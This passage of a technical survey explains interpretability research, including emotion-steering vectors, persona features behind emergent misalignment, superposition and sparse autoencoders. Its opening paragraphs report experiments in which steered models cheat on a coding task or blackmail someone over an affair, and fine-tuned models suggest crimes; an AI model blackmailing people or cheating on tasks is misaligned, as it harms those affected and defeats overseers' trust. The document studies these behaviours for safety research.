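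These directions also control vocabulary. Adding the "desperate" direction makes words such as "urgent" more likely, and steering away from "calm" filled some of the model's reasoning with capital letters and outbursts. In those runs, the model may have cheated partly because of the agitated text it had just written. That does not explain one run steered towards "desperate", in which the model cheated on the coding task without any visible sign of emotion.

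The names of the directions are only a rough guide to their effects. Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common. Adding a small amount of "angry" made it more common, but a large amount made it less common, because the model then tended to expose the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage. The researchers do not take any of this as evidence that the model feels emotions.

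Sofroniew and colleagues also found that the directions were nearly the same whether the speaker was the user, the AI assistant or a character with a generic name. The directions were similarly active before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The model probably learned them to predict what people in ordinary text would do next, and later used them when producing the assistant's behavior.

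### Persona features and the spread of bad training

If one feature influences many kinds of answer, training that strengthens it for one kind should change the others too. This appears to happen in emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad answers makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code.

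Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced this misalignment by training models on 6,000 examples of wrong advice in a single field, such as health or car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. Training on correct advice in the same fields had no such effect, so the subject and format of the examples cannot be responsible.

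The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder to look for features that had become more active. They took the 1,000 most promising of its 2.1 million features and steered the original model with each. The feature with the strongest control over misalignment responds to speech by morally questionable characters, and they named it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. The change in its activity also separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one.

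Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning strengthens whatever makes the bad answers more likely, including features the model already has for the kind of character who would give them. Making such a feature more active reduces the training error on bad car advice, but it also affects answers about money, politics and other subjects. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models, where steering with a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. When they searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

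The toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal acts but not give more false answers, while a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase false answers. Several of the ten most influential features involve sarcasm, so fine-tuning may spread a style of writing rather than a type of character.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same answer twice, once with instructions describing the speaker as reckless and once as cautious. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activations had to come from the description. Nadaf extracted the main directions of this difference in four unrelated fields and found that they largely coincided. About 82 per cent of the shared structure lay outside the corresponding structure for writing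 style.

Removing these directions from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the directions represent more than style, at least in this model.

This result is weaker evidence that the general effect is fully separate from the narrow one, because removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad behavior it was being trained on. Another result fits the persona account poorly. Insecure code presented as teaching material, which should not suggest a malicious author, led to misaligned answers in 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of cases, compared with 1.8 to 5.2 per cent for the same code without that framing.

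Developers therefore cannot judge the safety of a narrow change in training by testing only the narrow task. General tests may also miss its early effects. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, broad misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature was already more active at 5 per cent, when the models still scored zero for misalignment, so monitoring it could give early warning.

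Repairs can spread in the same way. Wang and colleagues took a model that insecure code had made misaligned and fine-tuned it for just 35 steps on correct health advice, which left 0.5 per cent of its answers misaligned. After longer training, the model was less likely to write insecure code if it had been trained on secure code than if it had been trained for the same amount on health advice. A repair from an unrelated field can therefore restore good scores on general questions but leave more of the original fault than a repair from the same field.

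## Evidence of piecemeal, task-bound representations

A model can share features between tasks and still solve much of each task with rules that work only in familiar cases. Test scores may not reveal this, because the test data usually come from the same source as the training data. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call such rules shortcuts and argue that many of deep learning's failures are symptoms of shortcut learning. For example, a network that recognised cows by the grass around them would score well on typical photos but fail on a photo of a cow on a beach.

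A representation built from shortcuts would be of little use beyond its original task. But a fragmented network can still give correct answers, so some researchers have looked for fragmented representations in networks that perform well.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) propose the fractured entangled representation hypothesis: that ordinary training towards a fixed goal tends to produce representations with two faults. A representation is fractured if the network stores one concept, such as adding numbers, in disconnected pieces that it uses in different contexts. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, as when changing the hair colour in a generated image also changes the leaves in the background.

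Their main evidence comes from small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running it on every pixel draws the picture, and recording one neuron's activation at every pixel gives a complete image of what that neuron does. Nobody could do this for a language model, which has too many possible inputs.

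The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Visitors chose one or more of 15 pictures as parents, and the site randomly altered the networks that generated them to make the next generation. The site set no target, but one line of pictures eventually led to a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull's network in ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then gave the same design random weights and trained it by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error, to produce a skull that looks identical to the first.

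In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network instead builds the skull's two sides separately out of many irregular patterns, and symmetry appears only in the output.

The researchers then varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made an eye wink, and most changes kept the skull symmetrical. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture and almost always broke the symmetry. When the picture was an apple, one weight in the evolved network swung the stem from side to side, while weights in the trained network often changed the stem, body and colour together.

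Examining single neurons and weights may miss structure, since a network can represent a feature as a direction that combines many neurons. Kumar and colleagues therefore redescribed each layer of the trained network by its main directions of variation, but the network looked only slightly more orderly. They also varied the weights along random directions, and again only the evolved skull changed in sensible ways. These checks don't cover every direction, but they make it unlikely that the trained network is well organised in a way the earlier tests missed.

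The experiment covers only three pictures, and the researchers judged the results by eye. The comparison also favours the evolved networks. People selected those networks' ancestors, and the skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like a skull. The trained network had only one picture of a skull to learn from, and that picture doesn't show that mouths can open. Training on many skulls might have taught it this. Kumar and colleagues accept that possibility, but reply that Picbreeder produced well-organised networks without such examples, and that examples will always be scarce at the frontiers of knowledge.

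Their evidence from language models is much weaker. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but each time gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 got such sums right. GPT-4o could replace every other number in a list but failed to replace every other word in a sentence, perhaps because the result would have been ungrammatical. These are a few attempts on old models. Kumar and colleagues also point out that better answers from a later model do not prove that its representations are unified, because the trained skull is also perfect even though its representation is not unified. They are right, but this means good behavior can never count against the hypothesis, so any real test has to look inside the models.

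### Orbits without Newton's law

Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a force that also accounts for many other things. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would also learn something like Newton's law. The experiment had three steps:

1. Train a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet will be next. On new systems its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect.)
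2. Fine-tune the transformer to predict the strength of the gravitational force, using about 9,000 systems with one planet each and two known forces from each of 1,000 test systems.
3. Run a program that searches for a formula linking the predicted force F to the two masses, m₁ and m₂, and the distance r. Repeat this on five random samples of the predictions.

| Source | Formula |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | F ∝ m₁m₂ / r² |
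| Sample 1 | F ∝ (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1 / (1/r + m₂) |
| Sample 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Sample 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| Sample 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Sample 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

As a control, the researchers gave a simple model the true masses, positions and velocities. The program recovered Newton's law from that model's predictions in all five samples, so the search itself works.

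Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The particular formulas are weaker evidence for this than they suggest. The program could combine only addition, multiplication, sines, cosines, exponentials and inverses, so if the predictions follow no simple law, it will return whatever odd combination happens to fit the sample. The experiment still shows that the predictions do not follow Newton's law.

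A light planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, so it may be impossible to learn the mass from the orbit alone. The two known forces from each test system partly address this problem, because only the distance changes within a system. The researchers also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the recovered formula, F ∝ m₁ / e^r, was still wrong.

Failing such a test does not prove that a model lacks the representation. Vafa and colleagues also tested three leading language models of 2025, including OpenAI's o3. They gave the models a planet's positions and a few of the forces on it, without saying that the numbers were forces, and asked for the remaining forces. Most of the answers were poor. These models can state Newton's law, but they failed to apply it here, which is different from not representing it.

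In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the original failure. The orbit transformer divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and learned a separate vector for each bin, so at the start of training neighbouring bins were as unrelated as distant ones. Even after training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from these vectors with an R² of only about 0.86. A model that represents positions this poorly will struggle to work out the distances that gravity depends on.

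They then trained small transformers on exact coordinates and varied how many past positions each could use. Linear probes looked for the force and for the dimensions of the ellipse:

| Positions available | Force (R²) | Ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

When given a long history, the transformer represents the orbit much as Kepler did, and it predicts more accurately than the version that represents force. The absence of Newton's law therefore doesn't prove that the model has only disconnected fragments, because it may have a coherent representation of another kind. The result still gives some support to the single-purpose claim. An ellipse is enough to predict an orbit, so training put little pressure on the model to represent the force, which would be useful for many other problems. However, Liu and colleagues used probes rather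 than interventions, and they kept the sun's mass fixed, which makes the force much easier to represent.

### Arithmetic by many small rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used interventions to find out which parts of four open language models affect their answers to prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the last position, and the MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer there. About 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each of these layers are enough to do this.

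Most of these neurons follow a simple rule, or heuristic. One is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it makes every number in that range more likely. Others depend on whether a number is even, or on the range it falls in. Several rules together can give the answer, though no single rule does. Suppose one neuron makes numbers from 150 to 180 more likely, another does the same for 140 to 160, and a third for numbers ending in 8. The right answer, 158, is the only number that all three make more likely. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to rules of this general kind.

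To test whether the model uses these rules, the researchers switched off all the neurons that implemented a given rule. Accuracy on problems where the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, and fell less on other problems. The model still answered many of the affected problems correctly because other rules also supported the right answer.

Nikankin and colleagues found no sign in Pythia-6.9B that the rules were a temporary stage before the model learned a general method. Its developers had published copies from throughout its training. Rules already produced most of the answers in the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic, about a sixth of the way through training, and the final set of rules developed gradually from there. But all four models treat numbers up to some limit as single tokens (up to 1,000 in Llama3-8B), which makes it hard to add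 digit by digit as people do. Models that split numbers into digits may work differently.

This is strong evidence that these models do arithmetic piecemeal, but it does not mean their representations are unreadable or single-purpose. The researchers could describe most of the important neurons in words. More than half of the important neurons for each operation also mattered for another operation, though they may not follow the same rule for both. Claude 3.5 Haiku has a similar small rule, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and reuses it well beyond plain sums.

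### How Othello-GPT works out the board

Othello-GPT seems to be a good counterexample to piecemeal, task-bound representations, since it learned to represent the board from lists of moves alone. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and found that they learned very similar board features. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict the legal moves.

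*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, concludes that the network probably carries out these two steps using many independent rules that each cover a small part of the board. According to one rule, if a player has just moved to A4 and there are pieces on B4 and C4, then B4, C4 and D4 probably now belong to that player. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct the mistake. For the second step, the researchers found 610 neurons that almost perfectly detect arrangements of pieces that make a particular move legal. They could not rule out that the network also learned a single compact algorithm.

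Readers of the report objected that any fast parallel computation would look like this. A short program for finding legal moves also makes many local checks when it runs, and if it made them all at once, an observer might not recognise the program behind them. Working out the board one move at a time takes up to 60 steps, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so a large collection of local rules may be close to the best it can do. The report gives good reason to doubt that the network plays by a few general rules, as a person would. It does not undermine the evidence that the network represents the board, because changing that representation still changes the predicted moves.

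It is less clear whether the board representation helps with new tasks. Vafa and colleagues took a transformer already trained on Othello and fine-tuned it on small samples of boards randomly labeled 0 or 1. If its learning depended on the board, it should give the same answer for different sequences of moves that lead to the same board, and should tell different boards apart. It scored 0.70 on the first test and 0.62 on the second, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer with no previous training scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained one was especially likely to confuse boards that have the same legal moves, as we would expect if it had learned only as much about the board as its original task required.

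On more natural tasks, the same study found clear benefits from training on the game. When the new task was to say which colour had more pieces, the trained transformer was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for the untrained one. One possible reason the two tests gave different results is that an imperfect representation of the board is often good enough for comparing the number of pieces, whereas random labels require the model to distinguish every board from every other.

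### Whether fragments can become unified

The most common reply to this evidence is that larger models and more varied training will unify the fragmented representations. GPT-4's success at counting animals is consistent with this, and so is Anthropic's finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more of its features between languages than a smaller model does. Small networks can also change their method late in training, as in grokking, where a network first fits its training examples and only much later begins to solve new ones. Kumar and colleagues think grokking might turn fragmented representations into unified ones, but note that it can depend on the right settings.

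In *Are UFOs Real?*, a follow-up that shares two authors with the skull study, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) changed the training method instead of the scale. They trained a second network to compress and rebuild the first network's activations, and penalised the first network when the rebuilt activations were inaccurate. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so the penalty favours them. When they used this method to train networks to draw a Picbreeder butterfly, more of the neurons had symmetrical patterns. The method failed from some random starting weights, and the successful networks drew the butterfly's body slightly less accurately. Still, the results show that gradient descent can produce less disordered representations than those of the trained skull network.

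Sheppard and colleagues also tested the method on grokking. A small transformer learned division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96 as hours do on a clock. It trained on half of the 9,312 possible problems. With weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, it typically took 98,000 steps to solve 99 per cent of the other half. Adding the best version of the new method reduced this to 8,000. In some versions, a second network that kept its random weights also reduced it, to 33,000 or 41,000 steps. Part of the benefit may therefore come just from forcing the activations into a simpler form.

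Ordinary training can sometimes keep independent things separate without any such penalty. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) describes transformers trained to predict sequences generated by several independent processes. The models represented each process separately, even when they had enough dimensions to represent every combination jointly. This is evidence against the idea that training always entangles what should be independent, but ordinary text rarely divides into clearly independent parts.

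## Why single neurons seemed to have several meanings

A network can have orderly, reusable features and still be hard to read, because it need not keep each feature in its own neuron. Nikankin and colleagues could describe most of the neurons that mattered for arithmetic, but they examined them only on arithmetic problems. A neuron that follows a clear rule for sums may respond to something different in ordinary text. When researchers checked neurons on a wider range of inputs, they repeatedly found some that responded to several unrelated things. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists this first among the reasons the field moved away from studying single neurons.

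### A neuron for cat faces and car fronts

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports on thousands of hours spent studying single neurons, mostly in an image network called InceptionV1. Many neurons had a meaning that the researchers could state and check. For example, each neuron in one early-layer family detects curves at a different angle. When the researchers rotated an image that activated one of these neurons, that neuron's activation gradually faded and the neuron for the next angle became active.

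Another neuron, in a later layer, responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To test whether these share some shape or texture, the researchers used feature visualization, which adjusts an image step by step to make a chosen neuron as active as possible. The resulting images contained cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, and "not some subtle shared feature". Olah and colleagues therefore called the neuron polysemantic. Cammarata rejected this reading in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026).

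Polysemantic neurons make it hard for researchers to follow a computation from one neuron to the next. If a neuron for wheels has a large positive weight into a neuron for cars, the weight clearly means that wheels are evidence of a car. But if both neurons have five meanings, the weight stands for 5 × 5 = 25 connections, which nobody can consider separately. A path through three such neurons has 125 possible interpretations.

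A car detector in a middle layer of InceptionV1 provided the first hint of an explanation. This neuron detects cars by looking for windows above wheels. The next layer has no such neuron, and the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly seem to detect dogs. The network had already told cars and dogs apart, so an inability to distinguish them could not explain the mixture. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture, a later layer can still determine which one is present.

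### Describing and scoring neurons automatically

Nobody can inspect hundreds of thousands of neurons by hand. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave the job to OpenAI's GPT-4, which described all 307,200 neurons in the MLP layers of the older model GPT-2. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* sets out the three steps:

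1. Explain. The researchers run a large collection of texts through GPT-2 and record the neuron's activation at every token. GPT-4 reads the passages with the strongest activations and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. Simulate. GPT-4 receives only the description and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token.
3. Compare. The closer the predictions are to the real activations, the higher the description's score, up to a maximum of 1.

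Suppose a neuron's description is "words about the sea" and the text is "The ship left port". If the predicted activations for the four words are 0, 8, 0 and 7 and the real ones are 0, 7, 1 and 6, the description scores well. If the neuron also responds strongly to legal contracts, the predictions for those will be wrong and the score will fall. A polysemantic neuron can therefore score badly even when each of its meanings is simple.

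Most descriptions scored badly. OpenAI reports that just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3 per cent, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and that most of these neurons were not very interesting. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, a researcher's post, counts 5,203 neurons, or 1.7 per cent of the total, whose descriptions accounted for more than half of the variation in their activations. Cammarata, who started the project, gives the same percentage for neurons that are interpretable by its "most generous measure". Human ratings were also low in a 2023 Anthropic study of a different language model, which had one layer. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14 because the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

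But a neuron may score low because GPT-4 described it poorly. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did, and the average score rose when stronger models wrote them. A short phrase also can't easily cover several meanings, and some neurons may respond to a single thing that people have no word for. Newer methods try to fix some of these problems. For instance, *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) sorts a neuron's activations into clusters and describes each cluster separately.

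High scores can mislead too. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applies two stricter tests to GPT-4's descriptions. The first checks whether the neuron is active for all texts that mention the concept in its description and for no others. The second changes the neuron's activation to check whether the model uses it to handle that concept. Even the descriptions with the highest scores had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described. The 1.7 per cent may therefore overstate how many neurons GPT-4 described correctly, though it may also understate how many people could understand.

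The scores also concern only what activates a neuron. OpenAI points out that a neuron active at full stops could be preparing the model to write a capital letter or counting sentences, and its description would be the same in either case.

### Storing more features than there are neurons

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) turned the suggestion about cars and dogs into a testable theory. The theory relies partly on the fact that a layer of 512 neurons has room for only 512 exactly perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Two random directions of length 1 in 512 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.04 or −0.04, compared with 1 for a direction with itself. If a network stores features along nearly perpendicular directions, each active feature makes the others look very slightly active, an error called interference.

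The theory also relies on sparsity, which means that each feature is absent from most inputs. Elhage and colleagues use themselves as an example. Language models contain information about several of them, although their names presumably make up far less than one in a million tokens. A neuron reserved for one of them would rarely activate. When few features are active at once, they also interfere little with each other, so a network can gain more from storing extra features than it loses in accuracy.

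To see whether training really produces this arrangement, the researchers built small networks for which they knew the features in advance. The input **x** is a list of *n* numbers, one per feature. Each is zero with probability *S*, the sparsity, and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to compress the list into a shorter vector **h** of *m* numbers and then rebuild it:

**h** = W**x**

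**x′** = ReLU(Wᵀ**h** + **b**) = ReLU(WᵀW**x** + **b**)

Each column of W is one feature's direction, so W**x** adds up the directions of the active features, and multiplying by Wᵀ estimates each feature with a dot product. Adding **b** shifts these estimates, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between each feature and its final estimate, weighted by the feature's importance.

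One set of networks had 20 features of decreasing importance and only 5 dimensions. When every feature was always active, the networks stored only the five most important. As the features became sparser, the networks stored more of them, at first by making the less important ones share dimensions. Otherwise identical networks without the rectifier stored only the top five at every level of sparsity.

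### Three features in two dimensions

The arithmetic is easy to follow with three equally important features, A, B and C, and two dimensions. The best way to fit in all three is to point them at the corners of an equilateral triangle, 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5. If **b** is zero and every active feature has the value 1, the network behaves as follows:

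| Active features | Stored vector | Readings for A, B and C | After the rectifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the network recovers it perfectly because all the interference is negative and the rectifier removes it. When two are active, the network recovers each at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out completely.

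How much this matters depends on how often features are active together. If each feature is active 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that exactly two are active is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99, or about 3 in 10,000. The chance that all three are active is one in a million. The alternative is to give A and B a dimension each and always guess the average value for C. That produces a large error whenever C is active, which happens 100 times in 10,000. The average squared error is about 0.00015 for the triangle and 0.0099 for the alternative, which is roughly 65 times as large.

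The triangle does worse when features are common. If each is active half the time, its average error is 0.56, compared with 0.25 for leaving out C. The triangle's advantage with rare features also depends on the rectifier. Without it, the two readings of −0.5 would count as errors whenever a single feature was active, and the triangle would do worse than leaving out C even if each feature were active only 1 per cent of the time.

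Suppose the two stored numbers are the activations of two neurons. The first neuron's activation changes with all three features, and the second's changes with B and C. Rotating the triangle cannot give each feature its own neuron, because there are three features and only two neurons. But anyone who knows the three directions can read all three features. If superposition is why neurons look unreadable, the representation as a whole may still be readable, provided researchers can find the directions. Sparse autoencoders are designed to find them by learning a dictionary of many more directions than there are neurons.

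In this first toy model, the coordinates of **h** have no special status, as in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues therefore also put a rectifier on the stored vector, as real MLP layers do, and features then tended to line up with neurons. When features were common, many neurons represented just one, and as features became rarer, more neurons represented several. They also trained another network to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. Many of its neurons had one main feature with a large weight and one or more secondary features with smaller weights, so their strongest activations would seem to represent a single feature and their weaker ones several.

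### Other causes of polysemantic neurons

Polysemantic neurons are an observation, and superposition is only one explanation for them. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes several others.

A network may have no more features than neurons but still represent them along directions that don't line up with individual neurons. Suppose two neurons represent cats along (1, 1) and cars along (1, −1). These directions are perpendicular, yet both neurons respond to both cats and cars. Unlike in the triangle, rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each feature its own coordinate.

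Some tasks may even favour such an arrangement. The post describes a network with four neurons that learned to multiply two numbers, *x* and *y*. One can write the product as

*xy* = ¼[(*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)²]

and the network had learned approximations of the two squares. Its neurons therefore depended on both *x* and *y*, although it had more neurons than inputs. An observer who expected one neuron for each number would call them polysemantic. One could equally say that *x* + *y* and *x* − *y* are the natural features here and that the observer was looking for the wrong ones.

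A network might also use a code in which features are not directions. Three neurons that are either on or off could represent eight animals in binary, and each neuron would then be on for four animals that might have nothing in common. Some evidence suggests that real networks use non-linear codes. If features were directions, multiplying all of a layer's activations by the same number should make every feature stronger without changing which ones are present. When researchers did this in InceptionV1, the label for one photograph changed from "cougar" to "fire screen". Still, probes and steering work so often that most features researchers have found appear to be at least roughly linear.

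Finally, the mixture may be an accident of training. Gradient descent usually finds a good solution rather than the best one. If two features almost never occur together, putting both in one neuron barely hurts performance, so there is little pressure to separate them, even when the network has spare neurons. The post describes this as one of the most likely alternatives to superposition. Training can also merge features that tend to occur together in the data, perhaps because of something people do not notice, such as how a certain kind of camera processes images. This second explanation is less convincing for neurons whose meanings are clearly unrelated.

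The post gives no real-network example of polysemantic neurons that superposition cannot explain, and it accepts that superposition is probably responsible for many of them. But the cause affects how researchers should look for features. If features are stored at an angle to the neurons' axes, finding the right rotation is enough. If they are in superposition, no rotation works, and if the code is non-linear, even a dictionary of directions may miss part of what the network represents.

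### What researchers had seen in language models by 2023

Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far their results would apply to real networks, but their theory makes testable predictions. Rare features should share neurons, while some common and important ones should have their own. Several polysemantic neurons together should identify a feature that none of them identifies alone. Neurons that take part in superposition should also have large incoming weights and strongly negative biases, so that a little interference does not activate them.

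Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for these signs in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained probes for more than 100 features and limited each probe to a few neurons, sometimes just one.

Two-word phrases like "social security" are good candidates for superposition because they mean something different from their parts, a language has far more of them than a model has neurons, and only one can end at any given token. For 21 of these phrases, Gurnee and colleagues found many single neurons that almost perfectly distinguished the phrase from others that shared one of its words. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases, and one was active for both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

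The researchers solved the problem by adding together the activations of three neurons from one layer. All three respond to "social security", but each also responds to many other things. The sum separated the phrase almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. The weights and biases also fitted the theory, with the expected pattern much stronger in roughly the first quarter of the MLP layers than in the rest.

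This was the clearest evidence of superposition in real language models at the time, but it is indirect. Gurnee and colleagues inferred that there are more features than neurons without counting the features in any layer. A feature that needs several neurons may also be a composition of simpler features. For example, a model could represent a living female soccer player with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for soccer. A probe limited to one neuron would do badly and a probe using all three would do well, as with superposition, even though each neuron would have a clear meaning. Composition is a less natural explanation for "social security", because its three neurons do not seem to represent parts of that idea.

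Some neurons in the middle layers looked monosemantic because each responded almost only to one kind of context, such as French text, code in the programming language Go or US patent documents. When the researchers set the French neuron in the smallest model to zero, the model's average prediction error rose by 8 per cent on French text and hardly changed on other languages. In the largest model, which has about 524,000 neurons compared with 12,000 in the smallest, switching off a single French neuron raised the error by only 0.2 per cent. Such neurons fit the theory, since the language of a passage affects the prediction of almost every word in it.

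Proving that a neuron has only one meaning is very hard because, as Gurnee and colleagues point out, a sufficiently rare second meaning would not show up in a random sample of text. The French neuron also responded to French names in other languages, which may or may not count as a second meaning. Another neuron appeared to detect the titles of scientific papers, with a score above 0.95 on a measure where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. But titles made up less than half of the text that activated it, and the rest was section headings.

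Looking only at a neuron's strongest activations, as GPT-4 did when it wrote its descriptions, can be just as misleading. The researchers ran 10 billion tokens through the smallest model and listed the 20 examples that most strongly activated the "prime factors" neuron. In 16 of them, the neuron was responding to part of a German word beginning with "Schönhe".

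## How sparse autoencoders find features, and what they found

To read features that share neurons, researchers must first find each feature's direction. Since 2023, the main tool for this has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns to rebuild the activations of the network being studied from a few entries of a large dictionary. Each entry is a direction, which researchers treat as a candidate feature. Barez and colleagues trace the method to decades of work on sparse coding, which describes data as sums of a few elements from a larger set.

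An alternative is to build networks whose neurons have single meanings from the start. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, tried this by training language models in which very few neurons were active at once. This eliminated superposition, but many neurons still had several meanings, because such neurons can reduce a model's prediction error. Suppose, for example, that four equally common contexts each require a different next word, and that the model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron is on for only one context, the model predicts that word perfectly but has to guess among three words in the other contexts. Its average error is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for two contexts, the model always guesses between two words, and the error is ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the neuron with two meanings. Bricken and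 colleagues concluded that it was better to leave the model as it was and separate its features afterwards.

### Rebuilding activations from a few directions

Training an SAE involves five steps:

1. Run a large amount of text through the model and record one layer's activation vector at each token.
2. Encode each vector as a much longer list of numbers, one for each dictionary entry.
3. Set the negative numbers to zero, so that fewer entries are active.
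4. Rebuild the vector by multiplying each active entry's direction by its number and adding the results.
5. Adjust the SAE's weights to reduce a loss that penalises both inaccurate rebuilding and heavy use of the dictionary. The model's own weights stay fixed.

In symbols, the activation of entry *i*, the rebuilt vector and the loss are

fᵢ = ReLU(**e**ᵢ · **x** + bᵢ)

**x′** = **c** + Σ fᵢ**d**ᵢ

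loss = ‖**x** − **x′**‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

Here **x** is the model's activation vector, **e**ᵢ and bᵢ are the weights and bias that detect entry *i*, **d**ᵢ is that entry's direction, and **c** is a constant vector. The first term of the loss is the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt vector. The second is the sum of all the entries' activations, multiplied by λ, which the researchers choose. Each direction has length 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the activations tiny and the directions very long.

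The triangle of directions from the toy model can serve as a small dictionary, with A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose the activation vector is (2, 0.26), λ is 0.4 and **c** is zero, and the encoder uses the same three directions with a bias of −0.2 for each. The dot products are 2, −0.77 and −1.23. Adding the biases and applying the rectifier gives activations of 1.8, 0 and 0, so the rebuilt vector is (1.8, 0). The squared error is 0.2² + 0.26², or about 0.11, and the penalty is 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.72. The table compares this result with three other ways to describe the same vector.

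| Activations of A, B and C | Rebuilt vector | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8, 0, 0 | (1.8, 0) | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 2.15, 0.3, 0 | (2, 0.26) | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 3.15, 1.3, 1 | (2, 0.26) | 0 | 2.18 | 2.18 |

Two of these descriptions are exact, and so are infinitely many others, because adding the same amount to all three activations leaves the rebuilt vector unchanged. Accuracy alone therefore cannot determine which features are present. The penalty gives the description with a single active entry the lowest loss. But if λ were 0.1, using A alone would give a loss of at least 0.265, while the exact description with A and B would give 0.245. Whether this activation contains one feature or two therefore depends partly on λ, which the researchers chose.

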